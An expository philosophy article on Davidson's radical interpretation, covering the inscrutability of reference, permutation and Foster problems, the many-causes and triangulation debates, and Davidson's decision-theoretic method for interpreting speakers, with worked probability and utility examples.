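Nothing restricts φ to cities. We can make a name refer to any object by choosing a permutation that swaps that object with the name's usual bearer and leaves everything else alone. Williams (2012) notes in *Davidson on reference* that one fitting theory has "Aristotle" refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri. Sentences with "that" excluded the theory on which "snow" refers to grass, but they do not exclude theories built from permutations. If a speaker holds up a ball, prods it and says "That is red", then on a suitable theory "that" refers to the *Titanic*, and "is red" applies to the *Titanic* because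 the ball is red.

### Why Davidson accepted the result

In *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979), Davidson accepted the argument. In an example he gave later, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He thought this was no more troubling than having two scales for temperature.

Davidson had explained his reasons in *Reality Without Reference* (1977). He argued that words refer only as parts of sentences, and people use sentences to get things done, so the behaviour an interpreter can observe bears more directly on when sentences are true than on what words refer to. He concluded that reference is a theoretical construct whose only purpose is to serve a theory of truth. If several relations between words and objects serve that purpose equally well, nothing else can make one of them the correct one.

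Hartry Field had proposed the opposite order in 1972, which Davidson called the building-block approach. We first explain how a name is connected with its bearer, perhaps by some causal relation, and then explain the truth of sentences by the reference of their parts. Davidson doubted that anyone could do this. Williams sympathises, because even a good causal account of names for ordinary objects would not explain words for numbers and unobservable particles, or words like "every".

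Davidson compared reference with the unobservable entities of physics, but Williams shows that the comparison is imperfect. Physicists who introduced atoms to explain heat could then use them to explain why tiny particles jiggle in water, whereas reference seems to explain only the truth conditions of sentences. But this difference also helps Davidson, because if nothing else depends on reference, giving up facts about it changes little else in our picture of the world.

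Reference may also matter in another way, because people don't always speak in sentences. In an example Williams adapts from Robert Stainton, someone explains a seating plan by pointing at chairs and saying "the boss", then "a representative from the faculty board", then "Ada". If the speaker wrongly thinks that the chairperson is called Ada, we naturally explain what she does by her mistake about whom the name refers to. Davidson could reply that she is uttering the sentence "Ada sits here" with most of it left unspoken. Stainton denies this, and linguists have not settled the question. If Stainton is right, we could probably still keep a permuted theory by adjusting what pointing at a chair contributes, but the claim that only whole sentences are tested against the evidence would need some revision.

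It is also hard to say what Davidson accepted. The standard theory of French implies that "Londres" refers to London and not to Vienna, and the shifted theory implies the reverse, so nobody can consistently endorse both. Davidson resolved this by treating them as theories of two languages. On his view, we may take a Parisian to speak either one, because it is "not entirely an empirical question" which language a person speaks. Williams asks what makes "Londres" refer to London in the first of these languages, when the Parisian's behaviour is the same whichever she speaks. He thinks Davidson might have done better to say that a truth theory need only be useful for interpretation, a standard that two contradictory theories can both meet.

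### Whether the result is tolerable

Most people find the extreme thesis unbelievable. David Lewis called it a "Moorean fact" (after the philosopher G. E. Moore) that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation. He meant that we have better reason to believe this than to believe any premise of an argument against it. In *The price of inscrutability*, Williams gives this disbelief less weight, because serious philosophers have defended other unbelievable views and Davidson sincerely held this one. A defender of the thesis can also keep saying that "London" refers to London, if she treats this as a trivial rule for removing quotation marks and not as a report of a relation between a word and a city.

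Vann McGee raised a subtler problem in 2005. A permutation might swap London with Sydney, but London could exist without Sydney. In that case, either "London" names something that does not exist, or the permutation has to vary between possible circumstances, and what "London" names varies with it. Williams accepts that the thesis has these consequences but doubts that they are any worse than the thesis itself.

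Williams's own objection concerns reasoning. If a theory only has to fit whole sentences, an interpreter may apply the standard theory to whatever a speaker says before noon and the shifted theory to whatever she says afterwards. Every sentence still gets its usual truth conditions on every occasion, and any theory has to let some words change their reference between occasions, because "I" does. So there would be no fact about whether "Londres" keeps its reference over time. Suppose someone says "Londres est en Europe" just before noon and "Londres est au nord de Vienne" just after, and infers that a European city lies north of Vienna. The inference seems good because "Londres" refers to the same city both times, but on the mixed theory it refers first to London and then to Vienna. Williams concludes that the extreme thesis breaks the connection between valid forms of argument and good inference,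 and that this is unacceptable.

A defender of Davidson can reply that the mixed theory will never take anyone from true premises to a false conclusion, since each sentence has its usual truth conditions every time the speaker says it. But the ordinary explanation of why her reasoning is safe is lost, which is serious though perhaps not fatal. Davidson expected an interpreter to choose one scheme and stay with it, but the interpreter's evidence gives her no reason to. If she does so because it makes the theory simpler, simplicity may also be a reason to prefer the standard theory to the shifted one.

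### Lewis on natural meanings

Lewis at first tolerated the moderate thesis. In 1975 he wrote that we should be suspicious of any method that is supposed to settle whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of their stages. He changed his approach in the 1980s, after Hilary Putnam used an argument related to the permutation argument to claim that the world does nothing to fix what our words refer to.

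Lewis replied that some candidate meanings are more natural than others, and so more eligible to be what a word means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green up to a certain date, or blue after it. People's use of "green" before that date fits grue as well as it fits green, but green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, so "green" means green. Similarly, being in Europe is a more natural property than coming after a European city in an arbitrary circle. Only the predicates in the city example give us a reason to prefer the standard theory, since Vienna is as natural an object as London.

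An interpreter who measured simplicity in her own language would not get this result, because she might have a short word for coming after a European city, just as she might have the verb "to slerth". Williams reads Lewis as fixing a single language in which to compare theories, one whose basic predicates stand for the most fundamental properties. Putnam objected that any further constraint only adds more words, which also need interpreting. But Lewis meant that a property's naturalness helps to make it the meaning of a word, even if speakers have no word for naturalness and no theory of it.

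The reply still needs an account of what makes everyday properties, such as being a city, natural, and of how much naturalness should count when it conflicts with fitting what people say. It also gives up the idea that behaviour alone fixes meaning, because a fact about properties decides between two theories that fit the behaviour equally well. Meaning could still be public, since that fact is not hidden inside the speaker and any interpreter could take it into account.

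### One problem or two

Davidson embraced the permuted theories but thought he could exclude Foster's theories, the ones with added clauses. In *Permutations and Foster Problems*, Williams argues that the two are instances of a single problem. The permuted theory yields the ordinary T-sentence for "London is burning" as follows:

- (a) "London" refers to φ(London).
- (b) A name followed by "is burning" is true if and only if φ⁻¹ of what the name refers to is burning.
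- (c) So "London is burning" is true if and only if φ⁻¹(φ(London)) is burning.
- (d) φ⁻¹(φ(London)) is London.
- (e) So "London is burning" is true if and only if London is burning.

In the permuted theory, a canonical derivation ends at (c), because step (d) relies on a fact about permutations and not on the axioms for the words. A theory with the clause "and everything is identical with itself" also doesn't canonically yield the plain T-sentence in (e), since its canonical T-sentence still contains the clause. So if the correct theory must canonically yield that plain T-sentence, neither theory is correct.

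This only answers what Williams calls the "which theory?" question, about how to choose a theory once we have the target T-sentences. The "which data?" question, raised earlier for added clauses, is about how the interpreter gets those targets, and it applies to permutations too. People accept "London is burning" when London is burning, but φ⁻¹(φ(London)) is burning on exactly the same occasions. The interpreter could write either condition on the right-hand side of her T-sentence, or one with the clause about identity. If she writes the plain one, she excludes both sorts of rival theory. If she writes (c), the permuted theory passes and the standard one fails, and if she includes the clause about identity, Foster's theory passes. She can't determine which to write by making more observations of the same kind.

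### Whether Davidson could accept one result and resist the other

Williams doubts that Davidson's combination of views is coherent. Davidson could naturally reply that permutations change only what words refer to, while an added clause changes what a whole sentence means. He could accept that the reference of words, a theoretical construct, is indeterminate and still insist that "Marie dort" does not mean "Marie is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4".

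The defence depends on how finely we distinguish truth conditions. In 1979 Davidson said that the standard and permuted theories assign "equivalent" truth conditions, or even "identical" ones if our background theory tells us that φ is a permutation. By that measure, adding "and everything is identical with itself" does not change the truth conditions either, since logic is also part of the background theory. If we distinguish them finely enough for the added clause to matter, then a condition stated in terms of φ⁻¹(φ(London)) also differs from one stated in terms of London, because a person could think about London without thinking of any permutation.

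Davidson's requirement that T-sentences be lawlike does not separate the two cases either. It excludes clauses such as "and the earth moves", but it also excludes some permutations. Suppose φ maps a woman named Asa to her friend Beth. If Asa ran but Beth had never existed, the ordinary condition for "Asa runs" would hold and the permuted condition would fail. But Williams observes that φ could instead map Asa to the set whose only member is Asa, which exists whenever she does. The requirement allows permutations of that kind, as well as clauses that could not have been false.

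Luc's denial that the earth moves counted against the theory that put the earth's motion into the truth condition of "Marie dort". A villager might similarly think the world stops fifty miles south of Rome. If "Rome is a city in Italy" has a truth condition about the area 100 miles south of Rome, then by accepting the sentence he commits himself to a place he says does not exist. An interpreter who treats Luc's denial as evidence against the clause about the earth's motion should also treat the villager's denial as evidence against Davidson's own example. She is then left with permutations and clauses that nobody could doubt.

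The charge of inconsistency seems right, at least for those permutations and clauses. Davidson could have removed the inconsistency by accepting both results, but then he would have had to say that there is no fact about whether "dort" includes the clause about identity. That is odd, but not much odder than saying that there is no fact about whether "Rome" refers to Rome. Or he could have resisted both results by giving the interpreter a reason to write down the plain T-sentence. His suggestion in *Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* (1984) that causes matter, and that the whiteness of snow makes "Schnee ist weiss" true, does not by itself supply that reason. A fire in London is also a fire in φ⁻¹(φ(London)), so the cause of people's accepting the sentence is the same on either description. Causes would favour the standard theory if a name referred to whatever regularly causes people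 to use it, but Davidson had rejected that building-block approach.

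## Choosing among the many causes of an utterance

Davidson told the interpreter to take a speaker's simplest sentences to be about whatever regularly causes the speaker to accept them. But there are always many causes. When Kurt accepts "Es regnet", they include the rain, the cloud it fell from, the drumming on the roof and the signals travelling from his ears to his brain. In their 2005 book on Davidson, Lepore and Ludwig argued that a radical interpreter has no way to choose among causes like these, and that radical interpretation therefore cannot succeed.

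### Horses, or light from horses

The interpreter who studied the farmer Dano recorded that he accepts "Seta dun" when the horse is eating. She could have recorded something else. Whenever Dano sees the horse eating, light of a certain kind travels from the horse to his eyes. So she has two correlations to choose from:

> Dano holds true "Seta dun" at *t* if and only if the horse is eating at *t*.
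>
> Dano holds true "Seta dun" at *t* if and only if light like that from a feeding horse is reaching him at *t*.

The principle of charity lets her turn either correlation into a provisional T-sentence and credit Dano with the matching belief. On the horse theory he is talking about an animal, and on the light theory he is talking about what is reaching his eyes. The light theory fits all forty of his responses, while the horse theory fits thirty-nine. The difference comes from the evening when the horse had its head in an empty bucket. The light that reached Dano across the yard was just like the light from a horse eating out of a bucket, so his nod was correct on the light theory.

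Ludwig describes another way to get rival correlations. A cause produces its effect only given certain background conditions. Rain leads Kurt to hold "Es regnet" true only if he is awake and close enough to a window. An interpreter would normally treat his being near a window as a background condition, but she could treat the rain as one instead. She would then record that, when it is raining, Kurt holds the sentence true if and only if he is near a window. If she makes such choices systematically, she may end up with a very different theory of his whole language.

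The argument that Ludwig gives in a reply to two commentators comes to roughly this:

1. The interpreter's evidence for a T-sentence is a correlation between the speaker's holding the sentence true and some condition in his surroundings.
2. For each sentence there are many such conditions, and each gives a different provisional T-sentence.
3. By choosing conditions systematically, she can build complete theories from different starting points that fit all the speaker's behaviour equally well.
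4. She knows that the conditions differ, so by her own lights the theories give his sentences different meanings.
5. If there were no fact about which theory is correct, that would have to make sense from the interpreter's own standpoint.
6. It does not make sense from there, because she cannot regard a claim about horses and a claim about light as the same claim.
7. So at most one of the theories is correct, and his behaviour does not show her which.

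Ludwig gives two reasons for premise 5. First, it would be odd to hold that meaning is indeterminate and yet be unable to accept this whenever one interprets somebody. Second, Davidson made the interpreter's standpoint the basic one for understanding meaning, so he can hardly appeal to an indeterminacy that nobody could recognise from that standpoint.

The philosopher Frederick Stoutland complained in a review that Lepore and Ludwig simply assume that only one interpretation can be right. In *Radical Misinterpretation* (2007), they reply that they start from the interpreter's procedure and find the conflict there. They also grant that the interpreter knows which sentences the speaker holds true, so their argument does not depend on doubts about whether she can find this out.

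Premise 3 is the least secure. The light theory becomes harder to defend once the interpreter asks more questions. If the horse is behind the barn, Dano will probably shrug when she asks "Seta dun?" If the sentence were about light reaching his eyes, he would have no reason to shrug, because he can tell that no such light is reaching them. He may also take back his earlier answer after looking into the bucket, even though that answer was correct on the light theory. A defender of the theory could reinterpret the shrug and the retraction too, but each change would make Dano seem stranger, and charity counts against that.

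The more two conditions differ, the easier it usually is to find an occasion when only one of them holds. The rivals most likely to survive are close ones like Quine's "a rabbit is here" and "rabbithood is instantiated here", which are true on exactly the same occasions. Ludwig claims only that very different starting points seem possible in principle. The argument is therefore stronger as a challenge to Davidson, who needs some reason to think that no troubling pair survives, than as a proof that one does.

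### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson expected more than one theory of a speaker's meaning to fit the evidence, and he thought this was harmless. One person can say that it is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and another that it is 10 degrees Celsius without contradicting each other, and he held that two successful interpretations of a speaker are related in the same way.

To set up a temperature scale of this kind, we choose arbitrarily which temperature to call 0 and how large a difference to count as one degree. Suppose a cellar is at 10 degrees Celsius, a living room at 20 and a bath at 40. In Fahrenheit these are 50, 68 and 104. On both scales the bath is the warmest, and the step from living room to bath is twice the step from cellar to living room (20 degrees against 10, or 36 against 18). These are facts about the temperatures. The living room's number is twice the cellar's only in Celsius, so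 this ratio is a fact about the numbers, and it would be a mistake to ask whether the living room is really twice as warm. More than one assignment of numbers works because numbers have more structure than we use to keep track of temperatures.

Davidson compares the interpreter's sentences to the numbers we use in measurement. Ludwig illustrates the idea with a dog, although Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs. Rover wags his tail when a car pulls into the drive. We could say he believes that his master has arrived, or that his provider has. English distinguishes masters from providers, but nothing Rover does corresponds to that distinction, so either description tracks his behaviour if we use it consistently.

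Ludwig objects that this explanation works only if the interpreter's language is richer than the speaker's. Suppose Ruth is interpreting Anna and both speak English, though Ruth does not know that Anna does. Ruth finds two theories that fit everything Anna does. On one, Anna's word "horse" is about horses, and on the other it is about light. The difference is harmless only if, like the doubling in Celsius, it is a feature of Ruth's language that has no match in Anna's. But Anna also speaks English, so her language draws every distinction that Ruth's does. Since radical interpretation is supposed to work for any speaker, Ludwig concludes that the analogy cannot defend radical interpretation.

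In a footnote, Gross raises the good question of why the structure we measure with has to be richer than what we measure. Two identical square tables with one seat on each side have equally rich structures, yet there are eight ways to match their seats so that neighbours stay neighbours. English might have a similar symmetry. If both of Ruth's theories fit everything Anna would ever do, then swapping talk of horses with talk of light throughout must preserve every connection between sentences and behaviour. Anna distinguishes horses from light on either theory, but there is no fact about which of Ruth's words matches which of Anna's.

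This seems to answer Ludwig's point about richness, but the result is hard to accept. Horses and light are things in the yard as well as words in Ruth's vocabulary, and she would have to agree that there is no fact about which of them Anna is talking about. Anna could interpret Ruth in the same two ways, so Ruth would have to say the same about her own words. Ludwig thinks the difficulty ultimately arises because Ruth knows what she means by "horse" without observing herself, and relies on that knowledge when she judges that the two theories differ.

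Piers Rawling, who wrote his dissertation under Davidson, has another doubt about the analogy. When we switch from feet to metres, the objects and their order from shortest to longest stay the same. Rawling asks what stays the same when we switch between interpretations. It cannot be the speaker's beliefs, because we identify a belief partly by its content, and the content changes.

Even the number of beliefs a speaker has may differ between interpretations. Suppose a woman stranded on an island raises a hand to her head. On one interpretation she is signalling, and we explain the movement by what she wants to convey and what she thinks her companion will understand. On another she is scratching, which we can explain with fewer beliefs and desires, or none. In practice we could often find out which is right, for instance by seeing whether she does it when she is alone. But if both interpretations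 fit everything she would ever do, they share only her dispositions to move in certain ways in certain circumstances. Beliefs then look like a convenient way to keep track of those dispositions. Yet the principle of charity requires her to have beliefs, most of them true.

Ludwig suggests that Davidson could apply charity to each theory separately, requiring most of the beliefs a theory attributes to be true, whether or not another theory attributes the same ones. This removes the conflict with charity, but Ludwig admits that it does not reconcile the result with everything else Davidson believed. As Rawling points out, Davidson held that beliefs and desires cause actions such as raising a hand, which they could not do if they were mere bookkeeping devices.

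### Two people and a shared cause

After 1982, Davidson tried to narrow the choice of causes by bringing in another person, an arrangement he called triangulation. Two people respond to the same thing and also to each other's responses, as when Dano and a visitor both look at the horse and each notices the other looking. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes Davidson's remark that the idea is "as simple as that of ostensive learning", which is learning words by having someone point things out. Davidson added that the interaction helps to give the words a meaning, rather than passing on one that already exists.

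Ludwig (2020) explains in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* how this is supposed to help. A chain of causes leads to a lone creature's response, and nothing seems to mark out one link as the thing it is thinking about. With two creatures there are two chains, and they meet at the object. This excludes the light theory, because different light reaches Dano and his visitor, but both chains lead back to the same horse. The chains also lead back to earlier shared causes, such as the delivery of the hay and the birth of the horse, so Davidson proposed that the relevant cause is the nearest one they have in common.

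Ludwig tests the proposal on two people watching television. Suppose Rosa and Emil are watching the news when it shows a bridge collapsing in a distant flood. They gasp, look at each other, and both say, "The bridge has gone." The collapse leads to their responses through a camera, a satellite, the newsroom, the signal arriving at the house, the picture on the screen and the light in front of it. They share all these causes. The nearest shared cause is the light, but they are talking about the bridge. Choosing the most distant shared cause would be no better, since Ludwig traces the chain back to the Big Bang.

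Davidson could reply that television is not a basic case, and that people first learn words for things in front of them. That is reasonable, and the nearest shared cause does give the right answer for the horse. But it doesn't settle how much of the scene the speakers are talking about (the horse, its head, or the horse and its trough) or which feature of it. To identify the feature, Davidson recommended John Stuart Mill's methods, which are rules for finding a cause by comparing cases. The interpreter looks for what is present whenever people give a certain response and absent when they do not.

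The interpreter could try the same methods on Rosa and Emil. They would also say "The bridge has gone" without the television, if they were standing on the riverbank or a nearby cousin had telephoned. This suggests that they mean the bridge. But they would also say it if the bridge were still standing and the station had shown an old film by mistake, which suggests that they mean the picture. The interpreter wants to set the old film aside as a case of error, but to do that she needs to know what Rosa and Emil would count as an error.

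Claudine Verheggen, whose version of the argument Ludwig discusses, makes error central. She thinks the subject of a thought is settled because the speakers communicate and understand the difference between how things are and how they take them to be. If Rosa and Emil learned that the bridge was standing, they would say that they had been wrong, though they would have been right if they had been talking about the picture. Verheggen does not think that shared causes are enough to settle the subject, or even that they give a pair an advantage over a solitary creature. Two lions stalking a gazelle respond to it and to each other, but on Davidson's view they have no thoughts about it. A solitary creature can also compare its own responses to a table as it walks round it, looks away and back, and touches it.

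Ludwig likes this version but is not convinced. If the speakers settle the subject by deciding what they are thinking about, they must already have definite thoughts. He therefore considers another reading, on which we can attribute definite thoughts and the idea of error to people only together, and only when we find the whole pattern of behaviour that makes up communication. This is closer to Davidson, but a radical interpreter still has to discover the pattern, and Rosa's "We were wrong" is one more sentence to interpret. Admissions of error narrow the choice considerably once the interpreter can recognise them, but she needs an interpretation to do so.

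Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, had already concluded that looking for a common cause gives "minimal help". That is a little harsh, since a common cause does exclude everything that happens separately along the causal path to each speaker. But triangulation cannot show that behaviour is all that matters to meaning. Lepore and Ludwig point out that Davidson, in arguing from triangulation, assumes that an outside observer could find whatever makes a thought about one thing and not another.

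### Whether behaviour exhausts the facts of meaning

Davidson could still insist that if two theories fit all of Dano's behaviour, there is nothing left for either of them to get wrong. This is the premise that behaviour exhausts the facts of meaning. He based it on the public character of language, which Ludwig thinks can be stated in a strong form and a weak one:

- **Strong publicity:** any speaker could in principle interpret any other speaker, in any environment.
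- **Weak publicity:** for every speaker, there is someone who could interpret them correctly in some environment.

Strong publicity would give Davidson almost everything he wanted. If anyone can interpret anyone, someone with only behavioural evidence can do it too, so meaning includes nothing that behaviour does not reveal. Since such an interpreter has to rely on charity, it would also follow that all speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, and that no two of them think so differently that neither could understand the other. Weak publicity supports little of this, but Ludwig holds that it is enough to explain the public character of language.

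Children learn to talk from the people around them, but this supports only weak publicity. It shows that some people can find out what others mean, but they belong to the same species, have similar senses and needs, and usually live together for years. It does not show that a stranger could do so without assuming anything about the speakers' minds.

Stoutland denied that Davidson needed the strong principle, and he could cite Davidson's own remark about radical interpretation that "I have argued only that it *is* possible". Lepore and Ludwig answer with other passages, including one in which Davidson wrote that "meaning is entirely determined by observable behavior, even readily observable behavior". They also think that much of the interest of Davidson's project depends on the stronger reading. The milder claim would not help Davidson much anyway. Even if radical interpretation happens to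 work on human languages, there could still be more to meaning than behaviour. And if the many-causes argument is sound, it applies to ordinary speakers as well as to exotic ones.

Anna knows what she means by "horse" without studying her own behaviour, but she can't settle which theory is correct by telling Ruth what she means. Gross uses an example of Davidson's to show why. A speaker calls something green that the interpreter would have expected her to call blue. Either she means what he means by "green" and has made a mistake, or her word also covers bluish shades and she is right. Suppose she explains, "By 'green' I mean green, not green or bluish." The interpreter can accept that this is true and that she knows it, but he also has to interpret "green" in her explanation, so both readings are still possible.

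Davidson thought people resist this conclusion because they imagine a meaning as an object before the speaker's mind, which she can inspect and the interpreter cannot. Without defending this explanation, Gross argues that Lepore and Ludwig have given no separate reason to think what a speaker knows about herself could conflict with a fully informed interpreter's verdict. Their reason for thinking that two successful theories cannot both be right comes from the interpreter's side, and Gross doubts that even this depends on privileged self-knowledge.

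He considers two theories, one on which "Alpha is a gavagai" means that Alpha is a rabbit and another on which it means that Alpha is a squirrel. They cannot both be correct, because "rabbit" and "squirrel" are not synonyms in English, as anyone who interpreted the interpreter would discover. So Ludwig may be wrong to locate the basic difficulty in first-person knowledge, even if the many-causes argument succeeds.

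If behaviour doesn't settle which cause of an utterance fixes its meaning, some philosophers will conclude that Quine was right and that there is no fact about which one does. De Sá Pereira (2017) argues in *The Dead End of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson's failure leads back to this "semantic nihilism". His argument rests on pairs like "has a heart" and "has kidneys", not on the many causes of an utterance. He thinks neither charity nor lawlikeness can separate such pairs, so anyone who keeps to the radical interpreter's evidence should side with Quine. He takes this as a reason to abandon the method. He argues that people have thoughts before they have a language to express them in, so meaning must be based on something other than interpretation.

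He contrasts the two philosophers too sharply when he describes Davidson as rejecting indeterminacy. Davidson accepted it and expected it to be mild enough for every successful theory to be usable. The many-causes argument threatens that expectation more than the example of hearts and kidneys does, because indeterminacy between horses and light would not be mild. But the argument does not by itself lead to nihilism. Lepore and Ludwig use it to show that the interpreter is missing evidence, and Dano could still mean something definite. Someone who finds it obvious that Dano is talking about his horse can take that as a reason to give up the exhaustion premise and let the interpreter use other evidence.

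### Assuming that the speaker is like us

The most natural addition is to let her assume that Dano's mind resembles hers. She notices horses and cares whether they are eating, but she rarely thinks about the light they reflect. If Dano is like her in this, "Seta dun" is almost certainly about the horse. Similarly, Rosa and Emil care more about floods and bridges than about satellites. Ludwig thinks that such an assumption would greatly reduce the number of candidates.

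Lepore and Ludwig explain what would justify it. We know our own minds, and much about human minds depends on biology, which members of a species generally share. Since we know that the people we interpret belong to our species, we can reasonably expect a stranger to find the same sorts of things noticeable and worth talking about. Gross adds that in everyday life we rarely compare minds at all. We hear people make familiar sounds in familiar patterns and presume that they speak our language. He thinks that when this presumption is reasonable and correct, we know what they mean. He says it is "so much the worse for radical interpreters" if they cannot know this when ordinary speakers can.

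The assumption also suggests an answer to Williams's question of why an interpreter should leave the clause about identity out of the T-sentence for "Marie dort". When the interpreter sees someone asleep, she thinks that the person is asleep, not about identity, and she has no reason to suppose that French speakers are different. If she follows the principle of humanity, she already asks what she would believe in the speaker's place, so she may already have been relying on her likeness to the speaker.

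Davidson would have to give up a good deal in return. He wanted to explain meaning using only what any observer can see, but the interpreter would now be using what she knows about her own mind. He could no longer argue that speakers must be mostly right because interpretation would otherwise be impossible, since an interpreter with more evidence may not need to assume that they are. Without that argument, he would also lose his main reason for thinking that we could not be hugely mistaken about the world. And if likeness decides between two theories that fit all of Dano's behaviour, his behaviour does not make one of them correct.

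A defender might say that what Dano notices is part of his behaviour, since it shows in where he looks and what he reaches for. Much of what he notices does show in this way, and the more it does, the less the interpreter needs to assume. But she also has to decide what each glance or reach is directed at, and each has many causes of its own.

The reasons Lepore and Ludwig give for the assumption apply to human beings, and they are strongest for perception and basic needs, where biology matters most. They are weaker for subjects such as religion or etiquette, where upbringing may matter more. If the interpreter met a talking creature of another species, whose senses and needs she knew nothing about, she could not assume that it noticed what she noticed, and would have to find out from its behaviour.

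## Using choices and preferences as evidence

Davidson's interpreter has so far relied on which sentences a speaker accepts. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson gave her a different kind of evidence, namely which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true. She can record these preferences without knowing what either sentence means. She is then supposed to use them to work out how strongly the speaker believes things, how much he wants them, and what his words mean.

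### From gambles to sentences

Davidson came to this method from experimental psychology. At Stanford in the 1950s, he, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel offered people gambles and tried to measure their beliefs and desires from their choices. They borrowed Frank Ramsey's 1926 idea for separating a gambler's beliefs from his desires. Ramsey first looked for an event that the gambler thinks is as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If the gambler is equally willing to bet on heads or tails for the same stakes, he must think them equally likely. The experimenter can then use the coin to measure how much he values different prizes, and use those values to measure how likely he thinks other events are.

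The results of the betting experiments were hard to interpret. *Davidson: Decision and Interpretation* (Harnay and Rème, 2017) reports that people who won or lost several times in a row became more optimistic or pessimistic about later bets. The psychologist Ward Edwards tested whether people chose differently when he described the same bet with the loss before the gain. Davidson later treated it as well known that two descriptions of one option can draw different responses. He concluded that experimenters had been assuming their subjects understood the offers in the same way the experimenters did.

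A radical interpreter cannot assume this. Davidson added that she cannot even offer a bet until she has made progress with the language, because the speaker has to understand how the bet connects an event with a payoff. He therefore turned to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory, which does not need bets. Jeffrey assigned propositions both probabilities, which measure belief, and utilities, which measure desire. A proposition's utility is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand.

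Jeffrey's main rule is that the utility of a sentence is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the sentence is true. In Davidson's example, *s* is "The agent bets one dollar" and *t* is "The next card is a club". With P for probability and U for utility, the rule is:

> U(*s*) = [P(*s* and *t*) × U(*s* and *t*) + P(*s* and not-*t*) × U(*s* and not-*t*)] / P(*s*)

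Suppose the agent thinks that, if he bets, the chance of a club is one in four. If betting and seeing a club has a utility of 4 for him, and betting and seeing another suit has a utility of −1, then betting has a utility of ¼ × 4 + ¾ × (−1), or 0.25.

Jeffrey gave a utility of 0 to any sentence that is true by logic alone, since nobody gains or loses by learning that it is either raining or not. He called a sentence good if the agent prefers it to a logical truth, and bad if the agent prefers the logical truth.

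### Finding the connectives, then the numbers, then the meanings

The interpreter first looks for a way of joining two sentences that means "not both". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke and write it as a vertical line. It is useful because they can define "not", "and", "or" and every similar connective from it. For example, "*s* | *s*" means that *s* and *s* are not both true, which is the same as "not *s*".

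Davidson's test relies on the fact that a sentence and its negation cannot both be good or both be bad. Their utilities, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0. Suppose that Dano, the farmer, sometimes joins two sentences with the word "nak". The interpreter joins any two of his sentences with "nak", calls the result *v*, and forms the longer sentence "*v* nak (*v* nak *v*)". If "nak" means "not both", the longer sentence means that *v* and its negation are not both true. This is a logical truth, so she can use it as a benchmark.

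She finds that Dano would rather have "Seta dun" true than the benchmark, so "Seta dun" is good. If "nak" means "not both", he should not also prefer "Seta dun nak Seta dun" to the benchmark. If "nak" meant "and" or "or", "Seta dun nak Seta dun" would be equivalent to "Seta dun", so he would prefer it too, and "nak" would fail the test. If "nak" meant "neither … nor", the benchmark would be a contradiction, and Davidson assumed that nobody can choose to have a contradiction true. He concluded that if a connective of this kind passes the test for all sentences, and some sentences doubled in this way differ in utility, it can only mean "not both".

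She can then recognise "not", because adding it to a sentence always has the same effect on utility as doubling the sentence with "nak". Once she has the connectives, she can compare probabilities. Suppose two sentences are equally good, but Dano thinks it would be worse for the second to be false than for the first. He must then think the second more likely, since it takes a worse negation to balance a good sentence that is more probable. Davidson gave the exact relation:

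> P(*s*) = 1 / (1 − U(*s*) / U(not-*s*))

If U(*s*) is 1 and U(not-*s*) is −1, the probability of *s* is 0.5. If U(not-*s*) is −3, it is 0.75.

The interpreter assigns meanings to whole sentences only at this stage. She works in the same order as before, from logical words to remarks about what is happening nearby and then to everything else, but she now uses degrees of belief instead of plain acceptance. This helps most with words that are further from observation, because she can learn what the speaker counts as evidence from how the probability the speaker gives one sentence depends on the truth of another.

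Davidson thought choices and preferences were better evidence than a simple record of which sentences someone holds true. Such a record has no degrees, so it cannot show how strongly one sentence supports another. It is also not directly connected to action, since people act on what they want as well as on what they believe.

The interpreter still has to recognise a preference. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, ask how she could tell that someone picks a sentence because she wants it to be true, and not because she believes it. The interpreter also faces a reversal problem like the one about Dano's nods. If she reads all his choices backwards, she will find the same connectives and probabilities, because the test with "nak" works in both directions. But every utility will have the opposite sign, so Dano will seem to hope that his horse starves.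 This reading is mathematically possible, so she has to exclude it by assuming something about what people want.

### What the representation theorem proves

The method depends on the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 and Jeffrey built into his theory. Suppose an agent can rank all propositions other than contradictions in a single order from best to worst, and that, when two propositions cannot both be true, he never ranks "one or the other" above the better of them or below the worse. If these and a few more technical conditions hold, we can assign probabilities and utilities to the propositions so that they obey Jeffrey's rule and he prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when *X* has the higher utility.

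This result is striking because the ranking contains no numbers. But it shows only that we can represent the agent as having these beliefs and desires, not that he has them, as Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg pointed out in 2011. An interpretivist would reply that being correctly interpretable in this way is enough for having them. The theorem also leaves open which probabilities and utilities to assign, because more than one assignment fits the same ranking.

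Suppose *X* says that a coin will land heads, and Dano hopes it will. Here are two accounts of him:

1. *X* has probability 0.5 and utility 1, and not-*X* has probability 0.5 and utility −1.
2. *X* has probability 0.75 and utility ⅔, and not-*X* has probability 0.25 and utility −2.

On both accounts the weighted utilities add up to 0, and he ranks heads above a logical truth and a logical truth above tails. He thinks the coin is fair on account 1, while on account 2 he is fairly confident of heads but dreads tails more.

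The match may look like an accident because there are so few propositions to rank, so the next example has more. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. The table gives two accounts of Dano's attitudes to the weather, with utilities rounded to two decimal places.

| Proposition | Account A: probability | Account A: utility | Account B: probability | Account B: utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
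| sun | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| sun or cloud | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| cloud | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| sun or rain | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| cloud or rain | 0.70 | −0.86 | 0.55 | −1.09 |
| rain | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

Both accounts give the same order of preference, including ties, so no choice among these propositions would show which account is right. Yet he thinks cloud is more likely than sun on account A, and less likely on account B.

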